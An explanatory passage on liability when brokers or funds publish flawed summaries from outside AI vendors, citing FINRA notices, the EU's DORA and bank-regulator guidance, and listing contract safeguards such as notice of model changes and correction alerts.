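If a broker publishes a vendor's summary that contains an error, the broker normally answers to its regulator for it. FINRA told members in Regulatory Notice 21-29 that they remain responsible for supervising work they outsource, and in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act makes financial firms fully responsible for their legal duties when they use outside technology services. The British regulator likewise held a firm responsible for never switching on the news feed in a market-abuse monitor it had bought.

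Clients would usually complain to the broker or fund, because their contract is with that firm. The firm may then try to recover its loss from the vendor, but vendors often limit their liability by contract and state that users should verify the output. An analyst who relied on the summary is accountable to their employer and, in serious cases, possibly to a regulator.

The firm bears most of the risk from software it can't fully inspect. The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators acknowledge that vendors may not disclose their code, data or methods, but still consider it sound practice to learn how a product works and check its results. FINRA suggests that firms examine vendors of critical systems before signing a contract and continue to do so afterwards.

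Before committing to a vendor, a firm can ask for advance notice of model changes, access to rejected documents and their scores, and prompt warnings when the vendor corrects a summary. These warnings are especially valuable to analysts. An analyst who read the original summary at 13:05 and traded at 14:00 will not benefit from a corrected web page unless the vendor tells them about it.
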